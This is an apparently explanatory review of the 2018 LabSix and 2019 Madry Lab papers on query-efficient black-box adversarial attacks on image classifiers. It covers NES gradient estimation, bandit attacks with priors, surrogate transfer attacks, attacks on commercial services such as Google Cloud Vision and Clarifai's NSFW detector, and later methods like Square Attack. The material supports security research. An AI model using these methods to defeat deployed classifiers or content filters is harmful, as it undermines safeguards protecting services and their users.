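# Query-efficient black-box attacks on image classifiers: the LabSix and Madry Lab papers of 2018 and 2019

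## What a black-box attack is, and where the two papers came from

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns labels for it, such as "bagel" or "dog". In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send pictures to the classifier and read its answers, and uses these to search for a small change to a picture that will make the classifier mislabel it. Two papers by overlapping groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) greatly reduced the number of pictures an attacker has to send. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) deals with classifiers that charge for their answers or give only part of them. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2019) proves that the 2018 method is close to the best available to an attacker who starts with no information, and then improves on it by giving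 the attacker some information to start with.

### Classifiers, scores and adversarial examples

The classifiers in both papers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) briefly describes how they work. During training, the developer shows the network many images with known labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. After that, the parameters stay fixed, and the network gives any image a score for each label. Its answer is the label with the highest score.

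Both papers run their main tests on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 labels. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, list some of its scores for one photograph: 97.0% for "bagel", 1.15% for "guillotine", 0.07% for "pretzel" and 0.0006% for "grand piano". These scores are probabilities and add up to one across all the labels. Commercial services often return "confidence" values that don't add up to one.

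The network receives the photograph as a list of numbers. Inception v3 takes 299 × 299 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 268,203 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated bound, so that the classifier mislabels it. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value may move by more than ε. The 2018 paper mostly uses ε = 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. Moving all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 length of about 26, whereas an attacker with a small ℓ2 bound might concentrate the whole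 change in one patch of the picture. Results under one norm are therefore weak evidence about the other. Both norms are rough substitutes for "looks the same to a person", and Chen and colleagues call the choice of measure an open question.

An untargeted attack on an image of a bagel succeeds if the classifier gives it any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, such as "grand piano". Targeted attacks are harder and more informative as a test, since an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the classifier mistake one breed of cat for another.

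### Following the gradient

Attackers usually treat the search for an adversarial example as an optimization problem. The loss L(x, y) is small when the network gives image x's correct label y a high score, and grows as that score falls. An untargeted attacker looks for an image x′ within ε of x that makes L(x′, y) as large as possible.

What guides the search is the loss gradient. It records, for each of the 268,203 values, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little, and taken together these numbers give the direction in which the error rises fastest. Anyone who holds the parameters can compute the whole gradient at once by backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from the network's output to its input. This is the white-box case. The attacker then applies projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

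xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sₜ)

Here η is the step size, sₜ is the direction of the step, and Π brings the result back inside the perturbation bound. Under the ℓ∞ norm, sₜ is the sign of the gradient, +1 or −1 for each value, and Π clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, sₜ is the gradient scaled to length one, and Π scales down the total change if its length exceeds the bound. A targeted attack flips the sign of the step to lower the loss for the chosen label.

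PGD is an old optimization method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the case for using it as the standard attack. Mądry and his colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of small test images and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. From this and related experiments, they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments with handwritten digits and thumbnails, but both MIT papers take PGD as given. The remaining problem for a black-box attacker is how to get the gradient.

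### Why hiding the model seems to help, and two ways round it

A company can run a classifier on its own servers and sell only the answers, without releasing the parameters. Customers then cannot run backpropagation on the network, and Papernot and colleagues note that this makes the usual gradient attacks impossible. But by 2017 researchers knew of two other sources for the gradient, so keeping the parameters secret was not a good defence on its own.

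One was to borrow it from a different model. Adversarial examples often transfer: an image made to fool one network also fools another that does the same job. Papernot and colleagues used this against a digit classifier on MetaMind, an online deep learning service that returned only labels. They wrote 100 digits by hand, had the service label them, and trained their own network, called a surrogate model or substitute network, on the answers. They then shifted each image in the direction to which the surrogate was most sensitive, had the service label the shifted copies, and trained again, doubling the collection each round until it reached 6,400 images. The surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's network still mislabelled 78.72% of the adversarial examples built using the surrogate. That rate rose to 84.24% when the surrogate's training started from 150 images from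 a standard test set instead. The same strategy gave rates of 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

Those rates are high, but the problem was easy. The MetaMind images were 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images, the perturbation bound was ε = 0.3, six times what the 2018 paper allows, and any wrong digit counted as a success. The researchers had also created the target models themselves by uploading training data to their own accounts. Ilyas and colleagues point this out because the two Google services have similar names and are easily confused. The earlier attack targeted the Cloud Prediction API, which customers train on their own data, while Google Cloud Vision comes already trained on Google's data.

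On large photographs, surrogates did much worse at targeted attacks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs and five well-known networks. Untargeted examples transferred well, but when they built a targeted example on a single network, another network gave it the chosen label at most 4% of the time. Building each example against four networks at once raised the rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%, depending on the network. They then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial labelling service, without knowing anything about its model or training data. Of the targeted examples built on several networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content, but only 18% received labels close to the intended target, compared with 2% of those built on one network.

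The 18% is partly a matter of judgment, because Clarifai's labels differ from ImageNet's and Liu and colleagues had to decide by eye what counted as close. They also allowed heavy distortion. The images made from several networks differed from the originals by a root-mean-square of about 31 brightness steps, whereas a bound of ε = 0.05 would limit the change to each value to 13. Under that tighter bound, the rate would probably have been even lower. However, the attack needed no queries to Clarifai before submitting the finished images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. An attacker who cannot inspect the target has little way of knowing in advance whether the rate will be high or low.

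The other source of the gradient is the target itself. Add a tiny amount δ to one input value, query the classifier again, and work out from the new scores how far the loss has moved:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + δeᵢ) − L(x)) / δ

The symbol eᵢ means "change value i and nothing else". This is the method of finite differences, and its drawback is the number of queries it needs. One query gives L(x), which is reused for every value, and each of the 268,203 values then needs its own query. A single estimate of the gradient therefore takes 268,204 queries, which is the count that Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry give. The 2018 paper gives 536,406 for the same network. Both counts are correct, because the second is for the two-sided version used by Chen and colleagues, whose method the two papers are describing. That version measures the loss at x + δeᵢ and at x − δeᵢ, which is more accurate but takes two queries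 per value. With either version, the attacker gets one step of PGD from each estimate. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one Clarifai product, the two-sided step would cost almost $1,290.

Chen and colleagues knew this and avoided estimating the whole gradient at every step. Their attack, ZOO (for "zeroth order optimization", which uses only the values of a function), estimated the gradient for 128 values at a time and then updated those values. It also restricted the perturbation to a coarse grid of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, which it enlarged to the size of the photograph. For difficult images, it moved to finer grids as the attack went on and concentrated on the regions that had already changed most. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 photographs within 1,500 rounds, or up to 384,000 queries per image. It needed 15,227 rounds,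 or about 3.9 million queries, to get the bagel classified as a grand piano for the first time.

ZOO needed many queries, but it was far more reliable than a surrogate attack. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images, Chen and colleagues report success rates of about 97% for ZOO and of 5.3% and 11.48% for two surrogate attacks. So an attacker in late 2017 who wanted a particular wrong label on a full-sized photograph had to choose between a surrogate attack that would usually fail and ZOO, which might need millions of queries. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a reliable attack with fewer queries by using natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimate the gradient from the scores of a few dozen randomly perturbed copies of the image.

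### Three restricted settings

ZOO assumes that the attacker can query the classifier without limit and get a score for every label. Few commercial services allow this, so Ilyas and colleagues defined three more restricted settings and gave a real product as an example of each.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker still gets every score but can make only a limited number of queries, because of price, time or a usage cap. An example is Clarifai's "not safe for work" image detector, which returns a probability for any picture. After the first 2,500 predictions, it cost at least $2.40 per 1,000, so an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

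In the partial-information setting, the attacker sees scores only for the top few labels. Google Cloud Vision, for example, returns a list of varying length with confidence values that do not add up to one, and it publishes no full list of its labels. This is especially awkward for targeted attacks. If the attacker wants a photograph of skiers to be labelled "dog", and "dog" is not on the returned list, the attacker has no "dog" score to raise or to use for finite differences. Ilyas and colleagues found a way around this and got Google's service to label the skiers as a dog.

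In the label-only setting, the attacker sees no scores, only labels, perhaps in ranked order. Google Photos, which tags the pictures that users upload, is an example. A tiny change to an image nearly always leaves the labels unchanged, so a finite difference comes out as zero. Papernot and colleagues had already attacked MetaMind using only its labels. The 2018 paper added a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier under these conditions without a surrogate. It describes the Boundary Attack of Wieland Brendel and colleagues, which needs only the top label, as concurrent work.

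Ilyas and colleagues attacked only one of the three products, Google Cloud Vision. Clarifai and Google Photos are real-world examples of the restrictions. For controlled tests of all three settings, they used Inception v3 with part of its output withheld.

### Authors and dates

Andrew Ilyas, Logan Engstrom, Anish Athalye and Jessy Lin wrote the 2018 paper. All were members of LabSix, which describes itself as an "independent, entirely student-run AI research group" of MIT undergraduates and graduate students. The name refers to Course 6, MIT's number for electrical engineering and computer science. The attack uses the update step from the 2017 work on PGD, which MIT professor Aleksander Mądry co-wrote, but he is not an author of the 2018 paper.

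The 2018 paper had an earlier version, the preprint *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). The preprint already included NES, the partial-information attack and the result on Google Cloud Vision, but not the label-only setting. The group announced it on 20 December 2017 in a blog post, LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017). The same four authors replaced it with the 2018 paper, which they presented that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Stockholm. The preprint reports mean query counts and the 2018 paper reports medians, so their figures are not interchangeable.

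The 2019 paper, *Prior Convictions*, came out of Mądry's lab, which also hosts its code. According to *Why did my classifier just mistake a turtle for a rifle?*, an MIT News profile of Ilyas and Engstrom, both joined the lab in the autumn of 2018, Engstrom as a third-year undergraduate and Ilyas as a first-year doctoral student. The three had posted the paper online that July, a few months before Ilyas formally arrived. MIT News mistakenly says it was presented at ICML. The published version is labeled as a paper of the 2019 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

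## Estimating a gradient from a few queries: the theory and its limits

NES adds random noise to all input values at once, instead of testing them one at a time, as finite differences do. The resulting gradient estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, but attacks that use it still succeed.

### The NES estimator

Write F(x) for the number the attacker wants to change, such as the score for "grand piano". In the 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues begin by replacing F with a smoothed version, the average score over noisy copies of the image:

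J(x) = E[F(x + σδ)]

Here δ is a list of 268,203 independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, E is the average over those draws, and σ sets the size of the noise. The 2018 tests used σ = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step. Because of the smoothing, J has a gradient everywhere, even where F does not, as *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with a Directional-Gaussian-Smoothing Evolution Strategy* (2020) notes.

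The attacker cannot differentiate F, but does not have to. Write θ for a noisy image x + σδ and π(θ|x) for the normal density of such images around x. In the integral for the average, only the density depends on x, so the gradient moves inside and acts on the density alone:

∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ|x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)]

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which turns the integral back into an average. For normal noise, ∇log π(θ|x) is (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ. Therefore:

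∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σδ) δ]

The attacker can estimate the right-hand side with queries alone by drawing some noise, querying the noisy image, multiplying the noise by the score, and averaging over many draws.

Done literally, this wastes queries. If the score is near 0.5, each draw contributes about 0.5/0.001 = 500 times its own noise, whatever the gradient is, and these contributions cancel only over a huge number of draws. Ilyas and colleagues therefore sample in opposite pairs, x + σu and x − σu, and subtract one score from the other, which removes the common part:

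ĝ = (1/2mσ) Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The sum runs over m pairs, so it requires 2m queries. According to *Accelerating Evolutionary Strategy via Rao-Blackwellizing Realization of Uncertain Input* (2026), such two-point estimators are preferable in theory to one-point estimators. But *Guided evolutionary strategies* (2018), which uses the same formula, states that the estimator still has high variance and scales poorly with dimension.

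Each bracket, divided by 2σ, is a two-sided finite difference along the random direction uᵢ. For small σ it is close to uᵢ · g, where g is the true gradient, so:

ĝ ≈ (1/m) Σ (uᵢ · g) uᵢ

The estimate weights each direction by how much the score changes along it, with a positive weight if the score rises and a negative weight if it falls. The average of ĝ over all possible draws equals g, but any single estimate is almost entirely error.

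### Why a nearly perpendicular estimate still works

The usual measure of an estimate's quality is the cosine of its angle with the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With m random directions in d dimensions, the cosine is about √(m/d). The attacker learns only the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by the m directions, and a random subspace of that size contains on average m/d of the gradient's squared length. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* that m/d is the exact average of the squared cosine when the directions are perpendicular to each other, as random directions in so many dimensions nearly are.

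In the 2019 tests under the ℓ∞ norm, NES had 100 queries per step, enough for 50 directions. On Inception v3 this gives:

√(50 / 268,203) ≈ 0.014

That is an angle of 89.2 degrees. The cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, so doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries, and a cosine of 0.5 would take about 134,000.

The attack works because it takes many steps. Suppose the steps are small and the gradient hardly changes along the way. Each step moves the image slightly uphill and mostly sideways. The uphill parts all point the same way, so 100 steps climb 100 times as far as one. The sideways parts are independent and nearly perpendicular to each other, so 100 steps move the image only about √100 = 10 times as far sideways as one. The total change after 100 steps therefore has a cosine of about 0.14 with the gradient, ten times that of a single step. The sideways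 movement barely changes the loss, because the slope perpendicular to the gradient is zero, but it uses up some of the perturbation bound.

A single estimate from all 5,000 directions would also have had a cosine of 0.14. In this simple picture, splitting the queries over many steps therefore loses no accuracy, and it lets the attacker measure the gradient again as the image moves. Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. Their bound on the total number of queries does not depend on how many directions the attacker tests per step. A classifier's loss is not convex, and their analysis does not include a limit on the size of the perturbation, so I think the result helps explain why the attack works but does not guarantee that it will.

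In the 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the values, and set the other signs at random. They took a single step with ε = 0.05, and the classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. That rate may include images it would have mislabelled anyway, since Inception v3 gets about 22% of unmodified ImageNet images wrong.

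The 20% figure understates the estimate's accuracy, because half of the random signs were also right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. An NES estimate from 50 directions gets the sign of a typical gradient value right only about 50.5% of the time, which is like knowing 1% of the signs and guessing the rest. Matching the experiment's accuracy in one step would take roughly 17,000 directions, or 34,000 queries. The experiment shows that a very inaccurate gradient can fool a classifier, but an attacker with 100 queries per step still needs many steps.

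### Least squares and the equivalence theorem

The 2018 paper's analysis bounds the length of the NES estimate, but PGD discards that length when it takes the sign. The 2019 paper instead considers direction, defining the "gradient estimation problem" as finding, from a limited number of queries, the unit vector ĝ with the largest expected inner product E[ĝ · g] with the true gradient g.

Each finite difference gives the attacker one linear equation, aᵢ · g = yᵢ, where aᵢ is the direction tested and yᵢ the measured slope. Stacking k of them gives Ag = y, where A has k rows and d columns. With 50 equations and 268,203 unknowns, infinitely many gradients fit the measurements. Minimum-norm least squares, a standard method in signal processing, picks the shortest one:

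g_LSQ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

This is the projection of g onto the slice that the tested directions span. Apart from its overall scale, the NES estimate is:

g_NES = Aᵀy

The two estimates differ only by the factor (AAᵀ)⁻¹, where AAᵀ is a small k × k matrix of the inner products between the tested directions. If the directions have an average squared length of one, the diagonal entries are close to 1 and the others are typically around 1/√d, or 0.002. AAᵀ is then close to the identity matrix, so multiplying y by its inverse barely changes y, and the two estimates are nearly equal.

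This holds only when queries are far fewer than dimensions. With d independent directions and exact measurements, least squares recovers the whole gradient, while the NES average has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with the true gradient. *A stochastic subspace approach to gradient-free optimization in high dimensions* (2020) also notes that averaging over independent random directions does not recover the exact gradient, even with more than d of them.

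The formal theorem is weaker than this argument. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the inner product of g with g_LSQ exceeds its inner product with g_NES by at most a constant times √((k/d) · log³(k/p)) · ‖g‖². For 100 queries in 300,000 dimensions, this limit is 5/4 of ‖g‖², according to their appendix. But the difference can never exceed ‖g‖², because g_LSQ is a projection of g and the inner product for NES is never negative. The bound therefore adds no information in this case, although Ilyas and colleagues call it "non-vacuous". For 10 queries the limit is 1/2 of ‖g‖², while the inner product of g with g_LSQ is typically about 0.00003 of ‖g‖².

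Part of the problem is that one step in the proof multiplies by d instead of k when adding up k small terms. Correcting this would shrink the 100-query limit 3,000-fold, to about 0.0004, which is still slightly more than the typical inner product of 0.0003. The equivalence itself is sound. For 100 random directions in 300,000 dimensions, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ are within about 4% of 1 by standard results on random matrices, so the two inner products differ by at most about 4%.

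### What "optimal" means here

Ilyas and colleagues argue that least squares is optimal, and that NES is therefore close to optimal. They rely on two theorems. The first states that least squares has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator if the attacker knows A and the measurements carry independent Gaussian errors of equal variance. They apply this to the case where k = d. With fewer queries, no estimator can be unbiased for every gradient, because the measurements contain no information about the part of g perpendicular to all the tested directions. For that case they cite a theorem from a 1994 paper by Ron Meir, which states that the minimum-norm estimate has the least variance among estimates that fit the measurements exactly.

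If the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction, then any 50 perpendicular directions capture on average 50/d of its squared length. Cheng and colleagues also show that projecting the gradient onto the tested directions makes the best use of the measurements. With 50 measurements, an attacker with no prior information can therefore achieve a cosine of at most about 0.014 on average.

An attacker with about 100 queries can exceed this cosine, however, because opposite pairs use two queries to measure each direction. An attacker who queries the unperturbed image once and reuses its score gets 100 directions from 101 queries, which raises the cosine to 0.019. These one-sided differences are less accurate where the loss curves sharply, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

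The assumption that the gradient is arbitrary and unknown matters much more. Under Cheng and colleagues' formula, one direction known in advance to have a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient helps as much as about 2,700 random ones. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) derives a similar ceiling for attacks that see only labels. That ceiling is the square root of a sum, which adds the squared cosines of any directions known in advance to a term proportional to queries divided by dimensions. The 2019 paper uses such directions, called gradient priors, to exceed its own limit.

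The theorems also do not limit attacks that never estimate a gradient. Random-search attacks, for example, look for a wrong label by trying changes to the image and keeping those that help. Even for a gradient attack, the inner product with a unit vector is an imperfect target under the ℓ∞ norm, because the attacker uses only the signs of the estimated gradient.

### Why compressed sensing did not help

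Compressed sensing can recover a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements than there are numbers if the list is sparse, meaning that only a few coefficients are large in some known basis. A basis here is a set of patterns that add up to the image, such as single pixels or wavelets (small localized ripples). If loss gradients were sparse, an attacker could estimate them much better than with least squares.

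Ilyas and colleagues checked this on 5,000 random ImageNet images, using gradients from Inception v3. They measured what share of each gradient's squared length came from its largest coefficients in three bases: pixels, wavelets, and patterns built by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They found that none of the three made the gradients significantly sparse, but acknowledge that another basis might.

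In *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) later reported a weaker kind of structure in ImageNet attack gradients, which they measured at 100 points within random subsets of 1,000 dimensions. The gradients were "compressible", meaning that the sizes of their coefficients fall off quickly when sorted, though none has to be zero. Their compressed-sensing attack on Inception v3 succeeded on 90% of 100 images, against 78% to 81% for three older methods. It averaged 2,950 queries (59 rounds of 50), while the older methods needed between 1,590 and 2,400.

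Using wavelets reduced the number of queries needed. In *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021) changed only the larger wavelet coefficients and reached 96% success with an average of 1,662 queries. A method that averages random finite differences, much as NES does, had 78% success with 1,590. The comparison is loose because the 2021 test used 1,000 images, while the figures for the older methods are identical to those from the 2020 test on 100 images. The changes to the images were also large, averaging 13.7 in ℓ2 length, whereas the 2019 paper's ℓ2 tests allowed 5. Sparsity may therefore make attacks more reliable, but these results do not show that it would save queries under the tighter limit.

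## Controlled tests on ImageNet classifiers: NES, bandits and later attacks

The first controlled test of NES was in the 2018 paper's query-limited setting, where Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with access to all its class scores. They took 1,000 random ImageNet images, chose a random wrong label for each, and let each pixel value change by up to ε = 0.05. The attack produced the chosen label on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps of 50 queries each.

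A whole NES attack typically used about 4% of the queries that one-sided finite differences need for a single step. At Clarifai's price, the NES attack would cost about $28. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not run ZOO for comparison because it measures changes under the ℓ2 norm and runs for a fixed number of rounds, so the exact factor is uncertain.

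The high success rate is also partly due to the high query limit. Although the setting is called "query-limited", the attack could make up to a million queries per image.

### Two regularities in the gradient

At each step of NES, the attacker uses 50 queries to estimate the gradient, adjusts the image, and then discards the estimate. (The 2018 paper mentions momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps into the next one, but omits it from its formula for the attack.) In the 2019 paper, Ilyas and colleagues asked what an attacker could know about the gradient before using any queries to estimate it, and they measured two regularities.

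The gradient changes slowly during an attack. "Prior Convictions" (2019) ran NES on 1,000 random ImageNet images and compared the true gradients at successive steps. Their cosine similarity was typically about 0.9, and they stayed correlated even when a single step was as long as a typical perturbation bound. An attacker can therefore use the last gradient estimate as a starting point for the next one. The paper calls this a time-dependent prior.

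Some arithmetic gives an idea of its value. Suppose the attacker's current estimate has a cosine of c with the gradient, and that the gradient then changes in a way unrelated to the estimate's error. The old estimate has a cosine of about 0.9c with the new gradient. If the attacker combines it with m new random directions in d dimensions, the squared cosines roughly add:

c²(new) ≈ 0.81 c²(old) + m/d

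Over many steps, c² settles at (m/d)/0.19, about 5.3 times the value from the m directions alone. In this ideal case, remembering old estimates helps as much as making five times as many queries. With 50 directions per step on Inception v3, the cosine would rise from 0.014 to about 0.03.

The second regularity is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, as they tend to have similar colours. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average, separately for each colour. The cosine similarity between the result and the original gradient stayed "relatively high" even for large tiles. An attacker who relies on this regularity, their data-dependent prior, estimates only one number per tile for each colour.

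The attacks used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels. Covering a 299 × 299 image takes 50 × 50 of them, which leaves 7,500 unknowns in place of 268,203. With 50 random directions, the expected cosine with the tiled gradient is:

√(50 / 7,500) ≈ 0.08

That is six times the figure without tiles, and matching it without tiles would take 36 times as many queries. But the attacker wants the true gradient, so the 0.08 must be multiplied by the cosine between the tiled gradient and the true one. If that cosine were 0.5, the result would be 0.04, still three times the figure without tiles. If neighbouring values were unrelated, averaging over 36 pixels would keep only 1/36 of the gradient's squared length, so the cosine would be 1/6 and would exactly cancel the sixfold gain. Tiling therefore helps the attacker whenever neighbouring values are more similar than chance.

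Ilyas and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work when they say nobody had previously considered priors for this problem, since ZOO already searched on a coarse grid and momentum is a simple way to reuse old gradients. Their contribution was to measure both regularities and build an algorithm that uses them together.

### How the bandit attack works

In bandit optimization, a player chooses an action in each round and learns only the loss of that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is low if the guess points the same way as the true gradient. The attacker cannot see the true gradient, but can compare two guesses by moving the image a little along each and checking which move raises the classifier's error more.

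The attacker keeps a remembered vector v, which starts at zero and holds the best current guess. When the attack uses tiles, v has one entry per tile and colour. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw random noise u of the same size as v, and form two guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ sets how far the guesses differ.
2. Enlarge both guesses to the size of the image, move the image a short distance τ along each, and query the classifier with the two results.
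3. Update the remembered vector with a learning rate α: v ← v + α · [L(x + τ(v + δu)) − L(x + τ(v − δu))] / (δτ) · u
4. Move the image a distance h in the direction of v and bring it back inside the perturbation bound.

The attack ends when the classifier's label changes. Step 3 reverses a sign from the paper's pseudocode, because the pseudocode as printed would push v away from the gradient.

The method is similar to NES. Both queries include the remembered vector v, so for small moves its effect cancels in the subtraction, leaving the slope along u, which NES also measures with each opposite pair. So v is approximately a running sum of one-pair NES estimates, each taken at a slightly different image. For the ℓ∞ norm, Ilyas and colleagues use a different update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. This update makes v the hyperbolic tangent of a running sum, which has the same signs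 as the sum, and the ℓ∞ image step uses only the signs.

In practice, the two attacks differ mainly in how often they update the image. NES used 100 queries per step in the 2019 ℓ∞ tests, so 10,000 queries allowed 100 steps. The bandit attack takes 5,000 steps with the same number of queries. Each bandit step uses only one new measurement, but it also draws on everything learned from earlier steps.

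### The 2019 results

Ilyas and colleagues compared the attacks on 10,000 random ImageNet images, with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success. They tuned the settings of each method by grid search. The results on Inception v3 were:

| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries per success | Mean queries on images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
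| ℓ∞ | Bandits, time prior only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, time prior only | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

With both priors, bandits failed 4.8 times less often than NES under the ℓ∞ norm and 2.2 times less often under the ℓ2 norm. On the images that NES attacked successfully, bandits used 2.5 times fewer queries under ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer under ℓ2. The paper's discussion gives larger figures than its table: six times fewer failures under ℓ∞, and three times fewer failures and five times fewer queries under ℓ2. The abstract's claim of two to five times fewer failures is consistent with the table.

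The mean query counts per success understate the improvement, because bandits also succeeded on harder images where NES failed. This is why the time prior alone appears to save nothing under the ℓ∞ norm (1,781 queries against 1,735 for NES), even though it halved the failure rate. Failed attempts also use queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES used about 3,570 queries per image under the ℓ∞ norm, 2.3 times as many as bandits with both priors (about 1,530). Under the ℓ2 norm, the averages are about 5,370 and 3,120, a ratio of 1.7.

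The time prior alone helped much less under the ℓ2 norm, where most of the improvement came after Ilyas and colleagues added tiles. They did not test tiles without the time prior, so it is unclear how much tiles would have helped plain NES.

They also attacked ResNet-50 and VGG16, using the settings they had chosen for Inception v3. Under the ℓ∞ norm, bandits with both priors failed less often than NES, at 3.4% against 10.4% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG16, and used about half as many queries on average. Under the ℓ2 norm, the failure rates on ResNet-50 were nearly equal (10.1% for NES and 9.7% for bandits), but on VGG16 bandits failed more often, at 17.2% against 11.6%. On the VGG16 images that NES solved, the two attacks used almost the same number of queries, 1,244 and 1,219. They nevertheless wrote that bandits "consistently" outperformed NES. Better settings might have improved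 the ℓ2 results on VGG16, but an attacker who cannot see the target would have to use queries to find them.

These counts are not comparable to the 2018 median of 11,550 queries. The 2018 attacks had to produce a chosen label and could use up to a million queries, while the 2019 attacks could produce any wrong label and were limited to 10,000 queries. More than half of the 2018 attacks would have counted as failures under the 2019 cap. The 2019 paper says its method adapts easily to targeted attacks but reports no targeted results.

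### Attacks that skip the gradient's size

Later attacks outperform both MIT methods on the same kind of problem. The broadest comparison, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023; revised 2025), reimplemented 29 query-based attacks, 16 of which use scores, and ran them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. Its main comparison targeted ResNet-50, with bounds of 0.03 under the ℓ∞ norm and 3 under the ℓ2 norm. It allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks would not have fooled the network even once with 10,000.

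Among the attacks that estimate gradients from scores, they rank SignHunter first. Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly based it on the fact that an ℓ∞ attacker needs only the sign of each gradient value. As Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, the attacker changes every value of the image by the full ε, up or down, according to a list of signs. The attacker then flips the signs of a large block of values together, keeps the flip if the score moves the right way, and repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. Unlike NES, SignHunter uses no queries to measure the size of the gradient.

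Square Attack, the best of the random-search methods in Zheng and colleagues' ranking, picks a random square in the image, shifts each colour channel in the square by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. Each proposal takes one query. The method does not estimate a gradient, but it still uses the second regularity from 2019, because changing a whole square in the same direction makes sense only if neighbouring pixels affect the classifier in similar ways.

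*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) tested bandits and Square Attack with only 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. On an undefended ResNet-50, bandits fooled the network on 87.05% of images with an average of 252 queries per success, while Square Attack reached 99.47% with an average of 134. If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, bandits averaged about 350 queries per image and Square Attack about 140. On ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer, the success rates were 76.46% for bandits and 97.90% for Square Attack.

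The gap is smaller under the ℓ2 norm, at least on small images. In Javeri and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, bandits succeeded on 82.68% of images with an average of 546 queries, and Square Attack succeeded on 87.76% with an average of 466. Under the ℓ∞ norm, bandits, Square Attack and SignHunter each succeeded on at least 98% of the images. SignHunter ranked first among gradient estimators in *BlackboxBench*, but in this test it averaged 230 queries, more than bandits (186) or Square Attack (112).

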